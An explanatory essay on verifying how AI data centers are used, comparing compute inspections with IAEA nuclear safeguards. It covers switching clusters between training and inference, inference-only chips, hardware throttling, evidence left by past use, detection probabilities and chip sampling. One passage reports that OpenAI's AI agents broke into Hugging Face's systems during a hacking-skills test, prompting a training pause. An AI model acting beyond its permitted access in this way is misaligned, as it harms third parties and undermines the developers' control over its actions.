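A company that trains models and also sells access to them might have a rack of servers, each with eight accelerators. A program called a scheduler tracks waiting jobs and free machines. In the morning it assigns the rack to the company's chatbot. The servers start the chatbot's software, copy the model's weights from storage into the accelerators' memory, and begin answering questions.

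Late in the evening, when fewer people are online, the scheduler stops sending chatbot questions to the rack and lets it finish the answers in progress. It then assigns the rack to a training job, which loads its own software, a saved copy of a partly trained model and training data. That job ends at four in the morning, and engineers then use the rack to simulate airflow through a new cooling system. Later that morning, the rack goes back to running the chatbot.

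An inspector who stood beside the cluster for all 24 hours would have seen the same servers, cables and cooling pipes throughout. The fans might have sped up or slowed down with the heat from the chips. Instruments that record power or network traffic could have shown more.

Starting a new job on a cluster can take very little work. vLLM is an open-source program for serving models, and its recipe *DeepSeek R1* gives a single command for running a model with 671 billion weights on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.

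The servers then have to load the weights. At two bytes each, 671 billion weights take up about 1.34 terabytes. Loading them takes about 13 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second, and just over two minutes at 10. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the company's file system can deliver more than 40 gibibytes a second to one server when it retrieves stored results. At that speed the weights would load in about half a minute.

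Operators can halve these times by storing each weight in one byte instead of two, as the vLLM recipe does. They have to do this on eight H200s, whose combined memory of about 1,130 gigabytes is too small for the two-byte version.

Switching a cluster from one use to another takes longer than loading the model's weights, because the software also has to start and a training job has to load the extra numbers it keeps for each weight. A job that needs thousands of chips may also have to wait until enough are free.

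### What two operators have described

DeepSeek (2025) reports that it reassigns its servers every day. All of them answer users during the busy daytime hours, and at night some switch to research and training. The company answers users with Nvidia H800 chips and the same numerical precision that it uses in training.

Wenxuecity (2025) reported that DeepSeek put the cost of answering users for one day in February 2025 at $87,072, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. That implies an average of about 1,800 chips in use around the clock. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 2,048 H800s. Training the model and answering users therefore took similar numbers of the same type of chip.

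This is the company's own description, but the arrangement makes commercial sense. At $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100 eight-chip servers idle for an eight-hour night would waste $12,800. An inspector who visited at 3 p.m. and again at 3 a.m. would have seen the same H800s in the same racks, and would have needed the scheduler's records to find out which ones had been switched to different work.

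OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 were larger and less routine. During a test of hacking skills, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some training of Astra, its most capable model. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but still held back some small experiments.

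Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at one of its Stargate sites, in its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a cluster of that size had gone idle, it would have used much less power and given off much less heat, and a visitor might have noticed the quieter fans. But OpenAI could have given the chips to other jobs, and then the hall would have looked and sounded much the same.

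Even a visitor who found idle racks could not have told whether the cause was a safety pause, a fault or a gap between jobs. The restart on August 28 would have been just as hard to interpret, because chips that become busy could be starting any job.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's largest *planned* run as on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had *restarted* a run it had paused. If both statements refer to the same run, it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. An inspector could settle this from the job records if OpenAI had kept them and was willing to share them.

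### Why "training or inference" is too coarse

The August statement also shows that OpenAI had paused some inference in its *research* clusters, in runs where a model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Research clusters both train models and run them, whether finished or unfinished, and reinforcement learning does both in a single job.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, another program or model scores them, and the training software then adjusts the weights. The weights stay fixed while the chips generate attempts, so this step is inference by the usual definition, but it is also an essential part of a training run.

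If a model learns once from every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates during a training run, generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the run's arithmetic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that working out the corrections to a model takes twice as much arithmetic as running it. Learning from a token requires both steps, so it takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating the token.

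Text generation takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of their arithmetic, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. If they do arithmetic at only a fifth of the rate they reach while the model is learning, generation takes five units of time for every three of learning, or about 63 percent of the total. If the developer also discards half the attempts before the model learns from them, the share rises to about 77 percent. The real figures vary from run to run, but a rack in a reinforcement-learning job could easily spend most of its day on inference.

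A rule that restricts training but permits inference has to specify whether generating text during a training run counts as training. If only the arithmetic that changes weights counts, a developer could do much of a run's work outside the limit. If generation counts too, inspectors have to find out whether a rack is generating text for customers or for a training run, even though the chips do the same work in both cases.

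Research experiments are also hard to classify because they can mix training and testing. A team may train a small model for an hour, test it on a thousand questions, change one setting and start again. OpenAI described its work during the hold as smaller-scale training and evaluations.

Accelerators can run many jobs that don't involve AI models. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data center chip. Besides training and inference, the workloads included simulations of many bodies moving under mutual forces, cryptocurrency mining, and 3D rendering. Some workloads needed too much memory to run on the smaller chips, but switching a chip from one kind of work to another required no physical changes.

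Even if an inspector establishes that a cluster is answering users' questions, it could be running last year's public model or an unreleased one. The same model may also do more for some users than for others. For example, OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, while the version for the general public would refuse many requests to use them. The hardware would look the same whether it served the testers or the public.

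The user's aim is even harder to determine. Someone who asks a model to find a security flaw may want to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI's monitoring systems can examine the model's reasoning and actions, but the company warns that they may sometimes stop legitimate work by mistake. An inspector beside the rack has much less information. War on the Rocks notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

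### How data centers differ

Clusters are not perfectly interchangeable. A company that builds a data center only for training or only for serving users can save money by leaving out what that use does not need, and inspectors can see some of those choices.

| Feature | How the needs differ | Why it may not settle the use |
|---|---|---|
| Network between racks | In a large training run, copies of the model on different racks must keep combining their corrections. Copies that serve users can work separately | Fast networks can speed up serving too |
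| Storage | Training reads large datasets and regularly saves its progress | One storage system can hold training data and the files needed for serving |
| Location | Users get faster replies from a nearby site. Training can go wherever power is cheap | A site 3,000 kilometers away adds only about 30 milliseconds to a reply |
| Backup power | Customers notice an outage. A training job can resume from its last saved copy | The operator may be able to send customers to another site |

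DeepSeek uses the same file system for training models and for answering users. The system loads training data, saves copies of unfinished models, and stores intermediate results that speed up answers.

The network is probably the best clue of the four. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, explains that the time chips spend communicating and waiting for each other often limits large-scale training. If an inspector found only slow links between racks, that would be good evidence that the hall was not suited to a large training run, though training methods that need less communication weaken that evidence.

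A fast network reveals much less, because serving also benefits from one. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investment firm's analysis, cites a test of Nvidia's B200 GPU running DeepSeek's R1 model. Each GPU produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a rack where a fast network linked 72 of them. DeepSeek also spreads a model across several servers when it answers users. A company that only wanted to serve a large model cheaply would therefore have good reason to buy equipment that is also useful for training.

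### Chips sold for one kind of work

Specialized chips offer a more promising way to tell uses apart. They exist because generating text makes different demands on a chip from training.

A model with 200 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, a chip like the B200 has to read all of those weights from its memory, which takes 12.5 milliseconds at 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for that token is about 400 billion operations, which the chip could do in less than 0.05 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

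Operators reduce the waste by generating tokens for many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight several times after reading it. Even so, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) argues that mainstream GPUs have far too much arithmetic capacity and too little memory for this work. A chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory could generate text more cheaply, but would be slow at training, which needs a lot of arithmetic.

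General-purpose GPUs still dominate the markets for AI training and inference. The August 2026 survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls them the standard platform for both, partly because so much software already runs on them. Nvidia advertises its 72-GPU GB200 rack by how much text it can generate, but developers can also train models on it.

The large suppliers have begun to divide their products more clearly between training and inference. Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Nvidia added a rack of chips, based on technology from the startup Groq, that work alongside its GPUs to generate text. These labels describe the work each chip does most economically. The 8i is programmable and built for the matrix arithmetic that training also uses, so it can probably do some training at a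 higher cost. Groq's design is much less suited to training a large model because it keeps weights in a small amount of very fast memory on the chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether chips designed for inference could assure outsiders that no large training run was under way. It says buyers could probably repurpose some of these chips for training without much effort, and cites a 2023 blog post that describes doing so with Amazon's Inferentia. Others may be unsuitable for training, for example because they can perform operations only in a fixed order. Developers would also have a strong incentive to find ways around the limitations.

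Cerebras's wafer-sized chip is another reason for caution in inferring a cluster's purpose from its chips. The company sells it for generating text very quickly, but Tiell (2026), in *Accelerating innovation with smarter AI hardware*, reports that the drug company GSK used one to cut a training job from weeks to hours. Tiell works for a software company and was arguing for specialized chips, so the gain may be overstated, but the example still shows that the chip can be used for training.

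Buyers may also resist a strict division. In The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*, an analyst says companies with mixed workloads still lean towards general-purpose GPUs. DeepSeek could not reassign its daytime chips each night if they could only serve users.

### Chips designed to do some work badly

Researchers have proposed designing chips to perform poorly at restricted work, rather than relying on what manufacturers happen to sell. Rahman and Tajdari cite *Differential architecture*, a 2026 paper for a leading computer architecture conference, which proposes hardware that limits the performance of targeted applications. Such a chip would stay limited whatever software the operator loaded, much as the rebuilt core at Arak would have made less plutonium however its operators ran it.

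*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) tested how such limits could work by restricting the cache in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100 GPU. The cache is a small, fast memory that saves the chip from fetching the same data repeatedly.

The effect depended on the task. When a model reads a user's question, it processes many tokens together and keeps reusing data from the cache. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed this stage by up to 80 percent but hardly affected generating the answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed generation by 80 percent but hardly affected reading.

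The added circuitry would need fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements on a chip with billions of transistors. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second. Lowering the clock speed would also slow the chip, but it would affect a much wider range of work.

These results are better evidence for the general idea than for the feasibility of a chip that can serve users but not train models. Ma and colleagues simulated only inference. Large training runs rely on big matrix calculations like those a model uses to read a question, so a smaller cache would probably slow both training and reading. A chip whose cache was shrunk to hinder training might therefore take much longer to start answering.

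Ma and colleagues also wanted a chip that runs at full speed until someone triggers the limit. They treated when to trigger it as a separate problem, and suggested using either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. Using either one to enforce a rule on training first requires finding out whether the chip is training, which is the same problem inspectors face.

A permanent limit avoids this difficulty, but export controls have shown how engineers can adapt. Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 so that it could keep selling to China while complying with American rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the unrestricted chips, except for slower links to other chips and, in the H800, weaker performance in the high-precision arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. DeepSeek trained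 V3 on H800s despite these limits.

Chip designers can also recover some performance within the rules. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* found that chips designed for the American limits could process prompts 4 percent faster and generate answers 27 percent faster than an existing restricted chip. The paper proposes better-targeted rules, such as ones that specify features that make gaming chips inherently weak at AI.

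Another proposal, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is to use firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to restrict ordinary chips to either training or inference unless someone authorizes a change. Manufacturers could probably introduce this sooner than a new chip design, but an attacker who altered the firmware could remove the restriction. The paper does not claim that the method would be perfectly secure.

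An agreement could instead limit the network between servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a two-server prototype in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They found that a cap of 1 megabyte a second would prevent their ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, while still allowing inference. But loading the model exceeded the cap. At that speed, 1.34 terabytes would take more than 15 days to arrive, so operators would need an exception for loading, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used it for training.

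All these designs reduce the operator's flexibility, and they don't affect the unrestricted chips that companies already own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take one to four years to make inference-only chips a workable option.

Even if inference-only chips worked as intended, developers could still use them in reinforcement learning. The inference-only chips could generate attempts, and a smaller number of unrestricted chips could use the results to adjust the model's weights. In the illustrative calculation above, the inference-only chips could take over about 63 percent of the run's chip time. An inspector might therefore correctly confirm that none of the chips in a hall could train a model, even though the hall was supplying most of the chip time for a training run.

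## How fast a use can change and what traces remain

An inspection can establish how an operator is using a facility on the day of the visit. The faster the operator can switch to another use, the sooner that finding becomes unreliable. How much inspectors can learn about earlier use depends on the traces it left. Used reactor fuel keeps evidence of its history for decades. A computing cluster in a data center can change jobs in minutes, and ordinary chips keep no trustworthy record of what they computed.

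### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 and 2022 editions of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* give the same conversion times. The 2001 edition also lists the agency's timeliness goals, which are its target times for detecting a loss of material.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
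|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap containing either one | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

If a state removes material, inspectors have roughly the conversion time to discover the loss before the parts are ready. The IAEA's 2001 glossary therefore states that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. The agency's detection goals are at or just above the top of each range of conversion times: one month for material that takes up to three weeks to convert, three months for material that takes up to three months, and one year for material that takes up to twelve months. The agency uses these goals to decide how often to inspect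 each kind of material.

Monthly checks are a poor fit for metal, because a state could in theory finish its parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the next check. The agency is cautious in other respects. It assumes that the state has already built any secret plants it needs, tested the process and made the rest of the weapon. It also leaves out the time for transport and final assembly, which would give inspectors a little longer. It may set longer goals for a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

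These goals are meant to catch abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. Inspectors rely on the material balance to catch a state that takes small amounts over a whole accounting period.

### The equivalent deadline for a cluster

Conversion time is the time from a violation to its result, which differs from the time needed to switch a plant to another use. For a rule on large training runs, the equivalent is the time a cluster needs to finish a prohibited run. Large runs take weeks or months, according to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

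Inspectors could estimate the deadline from a cluster's capacity. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the limit, and one of 10,000 chips would take 289 days, even though the operator can switch jobs in minutes. By the IAEA's reasoning, inspectors should check the large cluster every month and the small one about every nine months.

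Fast switching makes each check less valuable. An operator could be using a data center hall to answer users' questions when inspectors check it at noon, and to train a model by one o'clock. To rule out any change by direct observation, inspectors would have to stay in the hall or leave instruments there. Occasional visits are enough only if inspectors can also find out what happened between visits, or if governments accept some chance of missing a violation.

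A developer that had lawfully trained a model to 90 percent of the limit could cross it in about three days on the larger cluster, leaving inspectors less time to detect the violation. Similarly, a state with fuel-grade uranium has already done most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. If an agreement also banned certain uses of a finished model, an operator could load the model, break the rule and delete the results within hours. Inspectors who visited monthly would almost never be there when it happened.

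### Evidence in dust and evidence in files

Some uranium, which the IAEA calls hold-up, stays in an enrichment plant's pipes, filters and work areas after shutdown. Workers recover part of it when they change filters or clean equipment, but uranium plated onto the walls of fixed pipes may come out only when they dismantle the plant. Inspectors who swipe surfaces can analyze particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across, so an operator would have to clean extremely thoroughly to remove them all. The cleaning would also produce waste containing uranium. Inspectors found uranium particles at Dair Alzour even after Syria had cleared away the ruins.

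Chemical residues vary more in how long they last. In soil, EMPTA mostly breaks down within days, while a breakdown product of sarin can last for years. Inspectors therefore need to know which compounds to look for and how long each one survives.

A training run also leaves evidence, including the finished weights, the checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and the scheduler's logs. These files last only if the operator keeps them. An operator could copy the weights to another site and erase the originals, and the copy would work just as well. The 1.34 terabytes of weights in DeepSeek's R1 would fit on a single large hard drive. Shavit warns that once someone has trained a prohibited model, others can copy its weights undetectably. Even if inspectors found the weights, they probably couldn't tell from them alone which cluster had produced them, or when.

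Ordinary deletion can leave recoverable data on a disk, and a large company also has backups, invoices and employees who remember the work. This evidence is more likely to expose a careless operator than a careful one, who could encrypt the storage and destroy the key. An operator could also edit a log to make a training run look like a weather simulation, whereas nobody can change the isotopes in a uranium particle already stuck to a wall.

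The chips are even less help, because the next job overwrites the weights in an accelerator's memory and switching off the power erases them. Shavit proposes adding firmware that would occasionally save a record for inspectors. In 2023 he noted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features this would require.

### A simple model of detection

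An illustrative model shows how the length of a violation, its traces and the inspectors' ability to recognize it combine. Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, on average once every T days. A violation lasts d days, and its traces last another τ days. On any visit in that period, inspectors have a chance q of recognizing what they find. The expected number of successful visits is q(d + τ)/T, and the chance of at least one is:

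Detection probability = 1 − exp(−q(d + τ)/T)

| Length of violation (d) | Traces last (τ) | Chance of recognition (q) | Average interval (T) | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | No traces | 1 | 30 days | 21% |
| 7 days | 365 days | 1 | 30 days | Nearly 100% |
| 60 days | No traces | 1 | 30 days | 86% |
| 60 days | No traces | 0.1 | 30 days | 18% |
| 60 days | No traces | 0.1 | 15 days | 33% |
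| 60 days | No traces | 0.1 | 3 days | 86% |

Whether inspectors ever discover the short violation depends almost entirely on whether it leaves traces. Without traces, they have to arrive during the week of the violation. Their chance of doing so is 21 percent, close to the 20 percent that the IAEA treats as "low" when it plans its accounting checks (its "high" level is 90 percent). With traces that last a year, inspectors will almost certainly discover the violation eventually, but their chance of discovering it before it ends is still only 21 percent. Late discovery may be enough to deter a state, but it would not recover a model that the developer had already copied elsewhere.

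For a 60-day training run, recognition matters much more. Inspectors would visit twice during the run on average. They would have an 86 percent chance of catching prohibited training if they always recognized it, but only an 18 percent chance if they recognized it one time in ten. Doubling the visits would raise that 18 percent only to 33 percent, and inspectors would have to come every three days to reach 86 percent.

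Slower switching would help inspectors less than better recognition would. Suppose the operator needed an extra week to change over at each end of the run, and inspectors could recognize the changeover as easily as the run itself. The chance of detection would rise from 86 to 92 percent with perfect recognition, and from 18 to 22 percent with poor recognition. Inspectors already have a good chance of being in the building during a long training run, so speed matters less there than the popular contrast between slow factories and fast computers suggests, and their main difficulty is telling what the chips are doing.

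For inspectors who are poor at recognizing training, the model also optimistically assumes that each visit has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. Suppose instead that training is easy to recognize at one site in ten and impossible to recognize at the others. Repeated visits to the same site would then usually fail for the same reason. The overall chance of detection would be about 9 percent with monthly visits and could not exceed 10 percent however often inspectors came.

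Visits at random times must include nights, when DeepSeek, for example, already switches some of its servers to training. An operator that trained a prohibited model for eight hours a night would need 180 nights to do 60 days of round-the-clock computing, and inspectors who came only during the day would never see the training.

### Notice longer than the switching time

If inspectors give more notice than the operator needs to switch to a permitted use, they will see only that use when they arrive. Only traces can then reveal the violation, and the detection probability falls to 1 − exp(−qτ/T). This is still nearly 100 percent if recognition is perfect and traces last a year, but it is zero if there are no traces.

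A changeover at a multipurpose chemical plant can take longer than the OPCW's notice period, so inspectors might arrive before workers have cleaned the vessels. Iran reported changing the Fordow cascades in one day, so even two days' notice could have given it time to change them back.

The operator of a cluster could save a checkpoint, stop the training run and start a chatbot, perhaps within an hour. Identity checks and a safety briefing at the gate could take longer than that. Two inspections of two days each would also delay a 60-day run by only four days. Shortening the notice period would therefore achieve less at a data center than at a chemical plant.

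### Continuity of knowledge

IAEA inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement of a uranium cylinder, rather than measure it again on every visit, if the seal is intact and the camera recording is complete. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." The Korea Times (2026) explains that inspectors lose this continuity when they go so long without oversight of material that they lose track of it.

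After a break in monitoring, inspectors can measure a uranium stock again and compare it with the last verified figure, but they cannot observe what a workshop made during the break. In June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had used under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, two of their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors could still count any centrifuges Iran showed them, but could not tell how many it had made.

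After a break in monitoring at a data center, inspectors could similarly recount the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. It would be much harder to reconstruct what the chips had computed in the meantime. If a trustworthy record of workloads stopped for a week, inspectors could not fill the gap by examining ordinary chips afterwards.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped fieldwork for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. It withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

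The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, reported that the agency could no longer establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or whether Iran was still enriching. It estimated that Iran had held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. If all 440.9 kilograms were at 60 percent, they contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

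The report described verification of this uranium as "long overdue" by standard safeguards practice. Under the timeliness goals in the 2001 glossary, inspectors would have checked the highly enriched uranium every month and the rest every year. According to an EU statement published by the EEAS, the agency could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

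Some inspections resumed. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for visits, and Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025) lists the Bushehr power station, the Tehran research reactor and three other facilities in Tehran. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. It ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

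In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, so it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran did not let it in. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the remaining inspections stopped.

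According to Tabnak's Persian text of the IAEA's November report (2026), the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June under which Iran could dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In September the IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

By 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the first attacks, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the IAEA could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Before June 2025 its inspectors had been at Iranian facilities almost every day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that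 the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors did carry out routine work at Bushehr that autumn.

Iran says it cannot accept normal inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency cannot conclude that no nuclear material has been diverted, which is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted some. Grossi said in June that the widespread impression was that the stockpile remained where it was before the 2025 attacks.

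If inspectors return, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare the total with the June 2025 estimate. A close match would resolve much of the uncertainty. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some while no inspectors were there.

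## What a visit to a data center can verify

Without reading a data center's software, inspectors can estimate how much computing its machines could do and be almost certain whether they are off. They can learn far less about what running machines are computing. For the checks below, inspectors would need the operator's inventory, the floor plans and a technician to open the servers.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | How sure the result is |
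|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count racks and servers, and open a random sample | High for declared chips, but no evidence about chips at other sites |
| Type and serial number | Read labels inside the servers and compare them with the manufacturer's sales records | Good, unless someone has copied or moved the labels |
| Power and cooling capacity | Read the ratings on transformers, generators and chillers | High as an upper limit. The chips may use much less |
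| Network layout | Trace a sample of cables between racks, and count the fibers leaving the building | Good for showing that fast links are absent. A cable that is present may carry anything |
| Undeclared rooms | Measure the building against its plans, and follow power cables and cooling pipes | High for a large hall, low for a single rack |
| Equipment off or sealed | Look for open breakers, unplugged cables, cold machines and unbroken seals | Very high on the day. Between visits it depends on the seals |

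Power equipment is bulky and hard to hide, so inspectors can use it to estimate how many chips a site can run. Suppose each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A site that can supply 15 megawatts could then run about 10,000 chips at full speed, even if it had 100,000 in its racks. Spare power capacity is weaker evidence of hidden chips, because operators often install power equipment for chips they have not bought yet.

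Inspectors could find an undeclared hall of 10,000 chips by following its thick power cables from the substation and its large cooling pipes from the chillers. But 16 chips fit in two ordinary servers and need only about 24 kilowatts, so an operator could keep them in a storeroom.

### Counting chips by sampling

In a visit too short to examine 100,000 accelerators one by one, inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n checks all find nothing is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is 299. About 300 checks therefore give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the hall holds 20,000 chips or 100,000.

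Smaller discrepancies take many more checks to detect. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 0.1 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 3,000. If 16 chips are missing from a hall of 100,000, they need to check about 17,000.

Inspectors also have to spread their checks across the hall, because an operator who wanted to move chips elsewhere would probably take whole servers. Many servers hold eight accelerators, so inspectors could check 304 chips by opening 38 servers. But if 1 percent of the servers were missing, those 38 checks would have only a 32 percent chance of finding a gap.

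Sampling from the inventory cannot reveal chips that the operator left off it. To look for those, inspectors would choose racks at random and check whether everything in them is listed.

Inspectors also need to check the serial numbers. On many accelerators a cooling plate covers the chip, so a technician has to take a server out of use to show the label. The manufacturer can confirm that a number is genuine and identify the model it belongs to, but someone could put a copied label on a cheaper chip. Inspectors could make later substitutions harder by adding their own tamper-evident tags on the first visit. Running a test program would give better evidence of what the chip is, but it requires access to the software.

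Counting chips is one of the few verification methods available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips at each site and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay there.

### The compute ceiling

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the shortest time it would need for a training run of a given size:

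Time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilization)

The table assumes that chips have a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and reach 40 percent of it in practice, a share called utilization. It uses the 10²⁶ FLOP limit from the earlier example and a much lower limit from a draft treaty.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
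| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Inspectors can count chips to rule out a large run at a small site. If a site with 10,000 chips opened three months ago, nobody can have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run there. A site with 100,000 chips would have had time for such a run in the same three months, but the count doesn't show whether the operator carried one out.

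The ceiling's accuracy depends on its assumptions, so inspectors should choose cautious ones. Chips can typically work about twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit numbers. At that speed and 50 percent utilization, the 10,000-chip site would need 116 days instead of 289.

Several sites could also share a training run. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as much capacity as one site with 100,000, though slower communication between them would waste some of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers. It says a state that breaks an agreement would probably spread its training out, even if companies that face no limits would use a few large sites.

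*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lower limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it because they believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would be strict by current standards, since they estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

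The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the table, they would take five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. The size limit therefore protects well against the most serious violation but very little against a smaller unapproved run.

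The 10²⁴ limit also makes sampling much more demanding. If 1 percent of the chips disappeared from a hall of 100,000, those 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. Negotiators would have to settle the compute limit before deciding how many chips inspectors should check.

### How four proposals use inspections

Researchers disagree about what visits can achieve. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use. They would have inspectors visit data centers to estimate each site's size and check that it follows any hardware rules. They think inspectors could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept activity logs.

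*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasizes tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips. Inspectors would exclude sites too small for a large run. The remaining sites would record what their chips did and try to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few to allow a violation. The proposal relies on physical access in place of some technical tools that do not exist yet.

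The draft treaty goes further by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, which largely prevents an operator from switching to a permitted use before a visit. This access does not help an inspector recognize training, so Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could distinguish training from inference. Inspectors could visit less often once those devices worked.

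In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including meters that count a chip's operations, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. Inspectors might therefore have to work without such meters for at least five and a half years.

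Ansari recommends devices that show signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, and does not expect hardware that nobody can break into. Inspectors would still have to visit to look for those signs, so better chips would change their work but not replace visits.

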